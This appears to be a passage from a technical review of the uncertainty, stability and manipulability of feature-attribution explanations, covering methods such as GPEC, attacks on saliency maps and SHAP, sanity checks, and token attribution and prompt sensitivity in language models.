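The interval also holds only for a given neighbourhood, baseline and trained model. Changing the kernel width or retraining the model could move the score far outside it. Even when BayesSHAP estimates a SHAP score precisely, the score does not necessarily show whether the output rises or falls near the input, by the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

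### GPEC and the decision boundary

A method without any sampling noise can still give similar inputs very different explanations. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, describe two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis. The decision boundary near them is winding, so the largest slope is in cholesterol for one patient and in sodium for the other. Their method, GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation UnCertainty), gives explanations in such places a higher uncertainty:

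1. Explain a set of reference inputs and, if the explainer is random, estimate the variance $v$ of each explanation.
2. Sample points on the model's decision boundary.
3. Measure the distance $d$ between each pair of boundary points by travelling along the boundary, and convert it to a similarity $e^{-\lambda d}$.
4. For any two inputs, average these similarities, with most weight on the boundary points nearest to each input.
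5. Use a Gaussian process with this average as its similarity function to calculate how much the reference explanations reveal about the explanation of a new input.

The path along a winding boundary is longer than a straight line. With $\lambda = 1$, two boundary points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37 if the boundary between them is straight, but only 0.05 if the path along it is three units long. Hill and colleagues prove that bending a boundary made of flat pieces lowers the similarity between any two inputs.

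If there is one reference input, and we scale the similarities so that each input has a similarity of 1 with itself, the uncertainty is

$$1 - \frac{k^2}{1+v},$$

where $k$ is the similarity between the new input and the reference. Without sampling noise, the uncertainty is 0.19 for $k = 0.9$ and 0.75 for $k = 0.5$. If the reference explanation has a variance of 0.2, the uncertainty for $k = 0.9$ rises to 0.33. The formula therefore combines the shape of the boundary with noise in the explainer, and BayesSHAP can supply the estimate of that noise.

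To test GPEC, Hill and colleagues trained models with increasing penalties on complexity, which should make their decision boundaries simpler. For boosted trees on a credit dataset, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25, while BayesSHAP's barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.018. On handwritten digits, a stronger penalty on the network's weights reduced uncertainty by similar amounts for all three methods, 67% for GPEC, 68% for BayesSHAP and 70% for BayesLIME. On small colour photographs, GPEC's estimate barely changed.

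GPEC's formula doesn't include the scores, so two explainers without sampling noise get the same uncertainty at the same input, even if one returns gradients and the other always returns zero. GPEC estimates how far explanations near a complicated boundary might differ, not whether a given explanation is wrong. In the example of the two patients, both gradients are correct. GPEC also uses only the boundary, so it can miss rapid changes in the predicted probability elsewhere. It currently works only for classifiers.

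The method is fast once the boundary points are available. Estimating the uncertainty of 100 explanations of census data took 0.11 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for BayesSHAP. Finding the boundary points takes extra time, and their quality limits the accuracy of the result.

### Attacks on explanations

Tiny changes to an image can transform its saliency map while leaving the prediction the same, as *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) and *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) showed. The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ shows why this is possible. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, a tiny step can change which feature ranks first without changing the output. Completeness does not prevent this, because it fixes the total of the scores but not how that total is divided among the features.

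These results are valid, but they are as much evidence about the network as about the explanation. The gradient really is different at the altered image, so the new gradient map is accurate there. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, an attacker who moves the input by $r$ can change it by at most $\beta r$. Smoother networks are therefore harder to attack, and Dombrowski and colleagues recommended smoothing as a defence. Kiourti and colleagues object to using such attacks to compare attribution methods, because the outcome also depends on how robust the network is.

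An attacker can also alter the model. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that adding the same function to every logit changes the logits' gradients without changing any prediction. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack and several of the same colleagues, describes an attack that exploits the unrealistic samples on which both methods rely. The earlier model of reoffending works in the same way. It uses race only when an input looks real, and most of the samples look artificial, so the explanation shows a harmless feature instead of race.

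Slack and colleagues expect BayesLIME and BayesSHAP to share this weakness if they use the usual samples, in which case the intervals would narrow around a false explanation. VARSHAP's independent noise can also produce unrealistic inputs, so the same trick should work on it too. Neighbourhood SHAP gave some protection in the reoffending experiment. A gradient at a real input needs no artificial samples, but a dishonest developer could still hide a dependence on race by using a model whose output changes only in jumps, because the gradient is zero between them.

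### Sanity checks

An explanation is too stable if it stays the same when the model changes completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether its saliency maps changed. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly did. The guided backpropagation maps therefore could not have explained much of what the network had learned.

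The check is still useful as a minimum requirement, but passing it proves little, because random scores that depend on the weights would pass. A method can also appear to fail even though its scores depend on the weights. Gradient × input gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights are, so its map of a white digit on a black background keeps the digit's outline even in a random network. That outline comes from multiplying by the input, and the scores within it may have changed entirely. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) lists randomisation among the standard kinds of test but leaves it out of its own comparison because it is usually more useful for deep networks.

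### Two comparisons from 2026

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several sources of instability in one index. They make a small, harmless change, measure the average distance $\Delta$ between the old and new explanations, and report

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

The change can be noise in the input, a redundant feature, the next step in a time series, a later training checkpoint or a slight shift in the data. Networks were tested on brain recordings, movement sensor data, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs, with ten random seeds.

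Their most informative experiment compares reliability over time with usefulness. They measured usefulness by training a linear model on the highest-scoring features and recording $R^2$, the share of variance the model explained.

| Explanation | Reliability over time | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average attribution | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Label only | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.87 |

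The two most reliable explanations were the least useful. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend combining the index with a test of usefulness. But "necessary" seems too strong, since the least reliable explanation in their results was the most useful.

The index is less suitable for ranking methods. It depends on the scale of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 can raise the reliability from 0.50 to 0.99. Their preferred method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction, so its perfect results are not experimental findings. One drift they report for SHAP is −0.29, although drift is a distance and cannot be negative. On the brain recordings, random scores drifted less over time (0.004) than integrated gradients (0.024).

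Their requirement for redundant features is also debatable. They delete the duplicate's score and compare the remaining scores with the explanation of a model that uses the merged feature. If the original model gives each copy a weight of ½, each has a slope of ½, but the merged feature may have a slope of 1. The index counts this difference as unreliability, even though both gradients are accurate.

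Pereira and colleagues measured accuracy and stability separately. They trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on 32 tabular datasets. For each class, they explained up to five cases that all three models got right and up to five that all three got wrong. Besides LIME and KernelSHAP, they tested feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. To measure stability, they made 20 slightly altered copies of each input. The table gives the range of averages across groups of models with similar predictive performance.

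| Measure | Better | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | higher | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Average change in explanation | lower | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| Largest change in explanation | lower | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.21 to 3.14 | 0.52 to 12.80 |

Pereira and colleagues call LIME the most robust of the three but not reliable, because its faithfulness was low. They suspect that the kernel width of 0.1 contributed to the low faithfulness, and it might also explain the stability. The datasets had 93 features on average, so nearly every random sample is far from the instance being explained, relative to that width, and gets almost no weight. The penalty in LIME's regression would then pull all the scores towards zero, making the explanations nearly constant and therefore stable.

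KernelSHAP may be unstable partly because of sampling noise. It used only 200 samples per explanation, which is few for 93 features, and Pereira and colleagues don't report using the same random samples for the original and altered inputs. Explaining the unaltered input twice would have shown how much of the change was noise. The result for feature ablation also calls for caution because, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge, the faithfulness test, like feature ablation, replaces features and records the change in output.

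Models that predicted better did not have better explanations. The number of features seemed to matter more, although its correlation with faithfulness and stability was only weak to moderate.

### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022) proposed simple measures of disagreement between explanations, which Madaan and colleagues also use to compare repeated runs. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. If one explanation ranks income, debt and age highest, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and credit score, their feature agreement for $k = 3$ is ⅔ and their rank agreement is 0. Madaan and colleagues set $k$ to 8 for the patient data, which has only eight features, so even random scores had perfect feature agreement.

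Disagreement between two methods is a sign of error only if they estimate the same quantity. Two runs of KernelSHAP with the same baseline should agree, and so should a gradient and the slope from a very small step, but a gradient and a SHAP score need not agree. In the running example $x_1x_2$, the slope for $x_2$ is 1 and its attribution is 0, and averaging them would estimate neither quantity. Choosing the method that agrees best with the others doesn't solve the problem either, because several methods can share a baseline that doesn't suit the end-task.

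### Uncertain input values

Sometimes the input itself is uncertain, as when a sensor is noisy. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) compare two ways to handle this, one of which is to show the resulting uncertainty in each attribution. In a linear explanation with weight $w_j$, the attribution is $w_jx_j$, so a measurement error of $\varepsilon$ changes it by $w_j\varepsilon$, the local slope times the error. They draw many possible errors and plot the spread of the resulting attributions.

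The other approach suppresses attributions to uncertain features by adding a penalty when fitting the explanation or training the model. In a wine quality example where the alcohol content was uncertain by one percentage point, suppression reduced alcohol's attribution from 2.5 to 1.3 and raised sulphur dioxide's from 0.9 to 1.4.

In Wang and colleagues' user study, showing people the uncertainty helped them understand the system but took them more time and did not improve their decisions. Suppressing the uncertainty improved their decisions and increased their trust and confidence. The researchers therefore favour moderate suppression, with the option to view the original scores.

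That option matters if the penalty changes only the explanation. The model still relies on alcohol as much as before, so a reader who sees the reduced score could underestimate how much a faulty measurement affects the prediction. If the penalty is part of training, the model relies less on the uncertain feature, and the smaller score is accurate.

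## Do these methods carry over to language models?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The methods described so far assume numerical features and, mostly, a single number as output. But a word can't be increased by 0.1, deleting a word may leave a prompt that no one would write, and two answers can differ in every token yet mean the same thing.

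### Three neighbourhoods for a prompt

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. We can compute gradients with respect to these numbers, so one way to define a prompt's neighbourhood is by small shifts of its embeddings. But almost none of the shifted embeddings correspond to real tokens, so the gradient describes inputs that no user can type. The closest real prompt, with one token swapped for a similar one, may be too far away for the gradient to predict the change in output accurately.

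Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply the first-order Taylor expansion to two prompts with the same meaning. Each layer of the model turns the embeddings into new vectors, called hidden states. If the hidden states of the two prompts differ by $\Delta h$, then to first order the log probability of a next token $y$ changes by at most

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \|\nabla_h \log p(y)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|.$$

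In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance $\|\Delta h\|$ between the hidden states of paraphrases grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but its product with the distance still rose. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push paraphrases apart, whereas image classifiers draw images of the same class together. However, the two sets of distances aren't directly comparable, because Liu and Chu scaled the image features to unit length. This limits any distance to 2, so a distance of 70 shows that they didn't scale the hidden states the same way. The bound also leaves out the Taylor error, which may be large at such distances.

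Their comparison of types of edit is more useful. In Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. A typo can split a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, so an edit that a person barely notices can move the hidden states further than a synonym does.

Deletion gives a second neighbourhood. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a reviewer liked a film as 0.8 for "not bad", 0.1 for "bad", 0.3 for "not" and 0.5 for an empty review. Deleting "bad" lowers the output by 0.5. With the empty review as the baseline, though, SHAP gives "bad" a score of only

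$$\tfrac12\big[(0.1 - 0.5) + (0.8 - 0.3)\big] = 0.05,$$

and gives "not" 0.25. Both results for "bad" depend on how the model handles the review "not", which nobody would write. Neither shows what would happen if the reviewer had written "fairly good" instead.

Paraphrases, the third neighbourhood, change many words at once but keep the meaning. Ideally the model's output stays the same, so paraphrases can be used to test whether a model depends on wording, but not which facts it uses. Testing whether it uses an applicant's income requires changing the income. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as a possible baseline for attribution. The scores would then add up to the change in output that the rewording caused, but a text and its paraphrase rarely match token for token, so someone would have to decide which token replaces which.

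### Comparing sets of answers

Most models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare whole sets of answers. They swap one token for a near neighbour in an embedding space, sample many answers to the original and altered prompts, and convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The token's score is the energy distance between the two sets,

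$$E = 2A - B - C,$$

where $A$ is the average distance between answers to different prompts, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances between answers to the same prompt.

For a yes-or-no question, the distance between two answers can be 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. If the original prompt gets "yes" 90% of the time and the altered one 10%, then $A = 0.82$, $B = C = 0.18$ and $E = 1.28$. If both get "yes" 90% of the time, $E$ is 0, although two answers, one to each prompt, would still disagree 18% of the time.

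Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a prompt in this way for seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and was 0.14 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They take this as evidence that different models depend on different words. Sampling noise may also have contributed, since none of the five highest-ranked words in their medical example had a statistically significant effect. Correlating the rankings from two runs of the same model would show how much of the disagreement is due to noise. Words that are close together in an embedding space can also have opposite meanings, so swapping one for the other is not always a small change.

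### Semantic entropy

The entropy of the exact text overstates a model's uncertainty, because it counts every rewording as a different outcome. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, as judged by a second model.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

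*HalluScan* (2026) estimates the probability of each group by its share of the $K$ sampled answers:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\text{answers in group } k}{K}.$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question about a capital city, and six mean Paris while four mean Lyon. Treating each text as a separate outcome gives an entropy of 3.32 bits, while grouping them by meaning gives a semantic entropy of 0.97 bits. This estimate can miss rare answers: an answer with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. Semantic entropy is also zero when a model makes the same mistake every time.

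### Uncertainty that comes from the wording

Semantic entropy for one prompt leaves out any uncertainty that would appear if the user had worded the question differently. To include it, draw a wording $W$ at random from a set of paraphrases and let $Y$ be the meaning of the answer. The total entropy splits into

$$H(Y) = \underbrace{I(Y; W)}_{\text{from the wording}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\big[H(Y \mid W)\big]}_{\text{within a wording}}.$$

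This is the same split as for an ensemble, with wordings in place of models.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to one paraphrase of a question and 0.1 to another, equally likely paraphrase. The average probability is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. The entropy of the answer to each paraphrase is 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from the wording. A user who tries only one paraphrase sees a fairly confident model. If the probability were 0.5 for both paraphrases, the total would still be 1 bit, but none of it would come from the wording.

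The result depends on which paraphrases are included and how likely each is. If 90% of users chose the first wording, the total would be 0.68 bits, of which only 0.21 would come from the wording. The result also depends on how many answers are sampled per wording. With only one, the estimated entropy within each wording is always zero, so all the estimated uncertainty appears to come from the wording.

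*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula with clarifications instead of paraphrases. For "Who is the president of this country?", each clarification names a different country, such as the US. Disagreement between the answers then measures the question's ambiguity, a form of aleatoric uncertainty. True paraphrases all ask the same thing, so disagreement between their answers can't come from ambiguity and points to a fault in the model. The formula doesn't distinguish between these two sources of disagreement.

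Hou and colleagues' experiments used GPT-3.5, now an old model, but they show that the difficulty lies in generating good clarifications. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the ambiguity score separated the two kinds with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. On a dataset of instructions with deliberately obvious ambiguities, the values were 0.81 and 0.66. With the datasets' own clarifications instead of generated ones, the method reached 0.90 on AmbigQA and 0.97 on the instructions. Poor clarifications therefore caused most of the errors on the instructions and many of those on AmbigQA.

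### How much does wording matter to current models?

Prompt sensitivity usually means that a language model's answers depend on wording, layout or other details that shouldn't matter. Early measurements found worryingly large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, and a study of 6.5 million cases that found paraphrasing changed the ranking of models.

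Some of this sensitivity came from how the answers were scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but 0.005 when another language model judged whether the written answer was right. They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact. Their human annotations support a weaker conclusion, because the answers to only 73% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong across all twelve templates. For hard science questions, the share was 52%.

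Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 13 models. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, and two automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. The models answered without random sampling. The table compares accuracy on the original wording with accuracy of the most common result across wordings, and gives the share of questions whose wordings led to conflicting results.

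| Benchmark | GPT-4.1, change in accuracy (points) | GPT-4.1, conflicting results | Qwen 3 32B, change in accuracy (points) | Qwen 3 32B, conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.1 | 30% | −0.7 | 35% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −1.2 | 21% | −2.8 | 26% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.4 | 15% | −1.9 | 16% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | −3.5 | 8% | −2.1 | 12% |

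Not every conflict is a serious failure. The factual benchmarks also count it as a conflict when a model declines to answer one wording and answers another wrongly. Without random sampling, a shift in the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% can reverse the answer, though the shift adds almost no uncertainty under the entropy split. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question, since human annotators confirmed 92–98% of the pairs they checked. With five paraphrases per question and an error rate of 5%, 23% of the sets would contain at least one changed question. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged.

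Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. When asked to paraphrase the question before answering, GPT-4.1 answered 41.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, up from 39.4%. Qwen 3 8B's share of correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 48% to 76%, so paraphrasing mainly made it guess more often.

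When a model is almost always right, a stable average does guarantee that few answers change. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 law-school admission questions with three sets of instructions: a plain request, an expert role with a prescribed method, and an order to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with all three, so at most 2.8% of its answers can have changed between right and wrong from one set to another. Claude Opus 4 was similarly stable, while the two smallest models varied too much to establish that the instructions made no difference. The study did not vary the wording of the questions.

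Newer models can still make mistakes because of a prompt's format. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), models were given prompts with worked examples for five legal classification tasks. GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored above 87%. On one task, GPT-5.4 gave 143 correct answers out of 154 when given a simpler prompt without examples.

Wording can also affect one kind of answer much more than another. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested how well small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models turn operators' requests into measurable service targets and reject invalid requests. Rephrasing lowered the rejection rate in 15 of 16 configurations, by up to 18.8 points. With examples in the prompt, most models lost no more than 2.5 points on valid requests but 4.4 to 11.4 points on rejection, so an audit using only valid requests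 would have missed most of the problem.

By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift when four models answered 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. The study compared rates over many prompts, so individual choices may still have changed. Open-ended tasks leave more room for variation. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores descriptions of alien creatures for novelty, Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 depending on the wording. This model's scores moved furthest from those for the baseline wording, but each average came from only ten answers. One wording also included the word "evolved", which adds information about the creature.

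### What token attribution scores

A token may be a fragment of a word, while a reader usually wants to know which sentence or document mattered. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores every token of a source text for every token of the response, so 1,000 source tokens and 200 response tokens give 200,000 scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) combines such scores into one per passage by adding the positive ones. A passage whose two tokens score 3 and −3 then gets 3 instead of 0, and a long passage can get a high total from noise alone. Treating each passage as one feature from the start avoids these problems.

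The choice of output is just as important. The log probability of a whole response is a sum over its tokens,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x),$$

so gradients and SHAP scores for the response are also sums of the scores for its tokens. But each term takes the earlier part of the response as given. If a response names Paris twice, the first mention may make the second almost certain, and the prompt then gets little credit for the second.

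The log probability also measures only one exact wording of an answer. Suppose an edit to the prompt lowers the probability of "It is Paris" from 0.90 to 0.30 and raises that of "Paris" from 0.05 to 0.65. The log probability of "It is Paris" falls by 1.1, although the probability that the model names Paris stays at 0.95. An attribution for "It is Paris" would therefore partly explain why the model answers in a full sentence.

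Raw logits are even harder to interpret. Liu and Chu found that in most of their models, the prompt template explained much more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. But as Srinivas and Fleuret observed for image classifiers, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a template could explain most of the variation in the logits and still have little effect on the answers.

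### What each method costs, and what an outsider can compute

The table shows how much work some of these methods take for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| Method | Access needed | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Model weights | 1 gradient |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | Model weights | 16 gradients |
| Deleting one token at a time | Probability of a given answer | 101 model runs |
| Swapping each token for 3 neighbours, 20 answers per prompt | Sampled answers and an embedding model | 6,020 answers |
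| Ten wordings, 20 answers each | Sampled answers and a way to group them by meaning | 200 answers |

The ten wordings show how much the answer depends on the phrasing, but they don't give a score for each token. Grouping the answers also takes work because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and 20 answers form 190 pairs (*Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, 2025).

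People who use a language model through an API usually can't access its gradients. If the API returns only text, without probabilities, they have to estimate the effect of deleting a word by sampling answers with and without it. With twenty answers, an estimated probability of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too large to detect the small effect that a single word often has.

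An outsider could instead analyse an open model as a stand-in. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the entropy from such a model measures its own uncertainty, not that of the model that wrote the answer. Attribution has the same problem. Rauba and colleagues found low correlations between models, which gives little reason to expect token scores from one model to apply to another.

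Users of an API may not see the whole prompt. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 through an API that adds the current date to the prompt. Over one week, accuracy on a set of hard science questions varied by up to 4%. Other daily changes in the service could have caused this variation, so it is weak evidence that the date matters. With Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers could set the date themselves, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased its effect. A different date changed the first few tokens of the reasoning, and the differences then grew. But long reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more consistent across paraphrases, so reasoning doesn't have the same effect on every model or every kind of prompt change.

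### Does attribution predict how an answer changes?

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates gradient × input, a gradient-based version of SHAP, deletion and a LIME-like surrogate on six language models. It keeps the response fixed and uses infidelity as a test, so the choice of random input changes can again determine which method scores best. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives to the token scores to capture some of the curvature that gradients miss. It uses controlled edits to test these scores on models as large as Llama 3.1 70B.

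*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. The method learns small edits to a model's internal states that make it behave as if it had received a different prompt. Integrated gradients divides the total effect among the edits. The researchers then remove one edit at a time, rerun the later layers, and correlate the measured changes with the attributions. They do this for Gemma-4-E4B-it and a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters.

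A weak correlation in such a test wouldn't necessarily mean the attributions were wrong. If either of two edits is enough to change the behaviour, removing one has no effect, but integrated gradients can credit both, as it did for the applicant with two incomes. The test also treats the measured change as the truth, which makes perturbation correct by definition. To compare the two fairly, one could use attributions and deletion effects to predict the model's answers to new wordings, then run the model on those wordings and see which predictions were closer.
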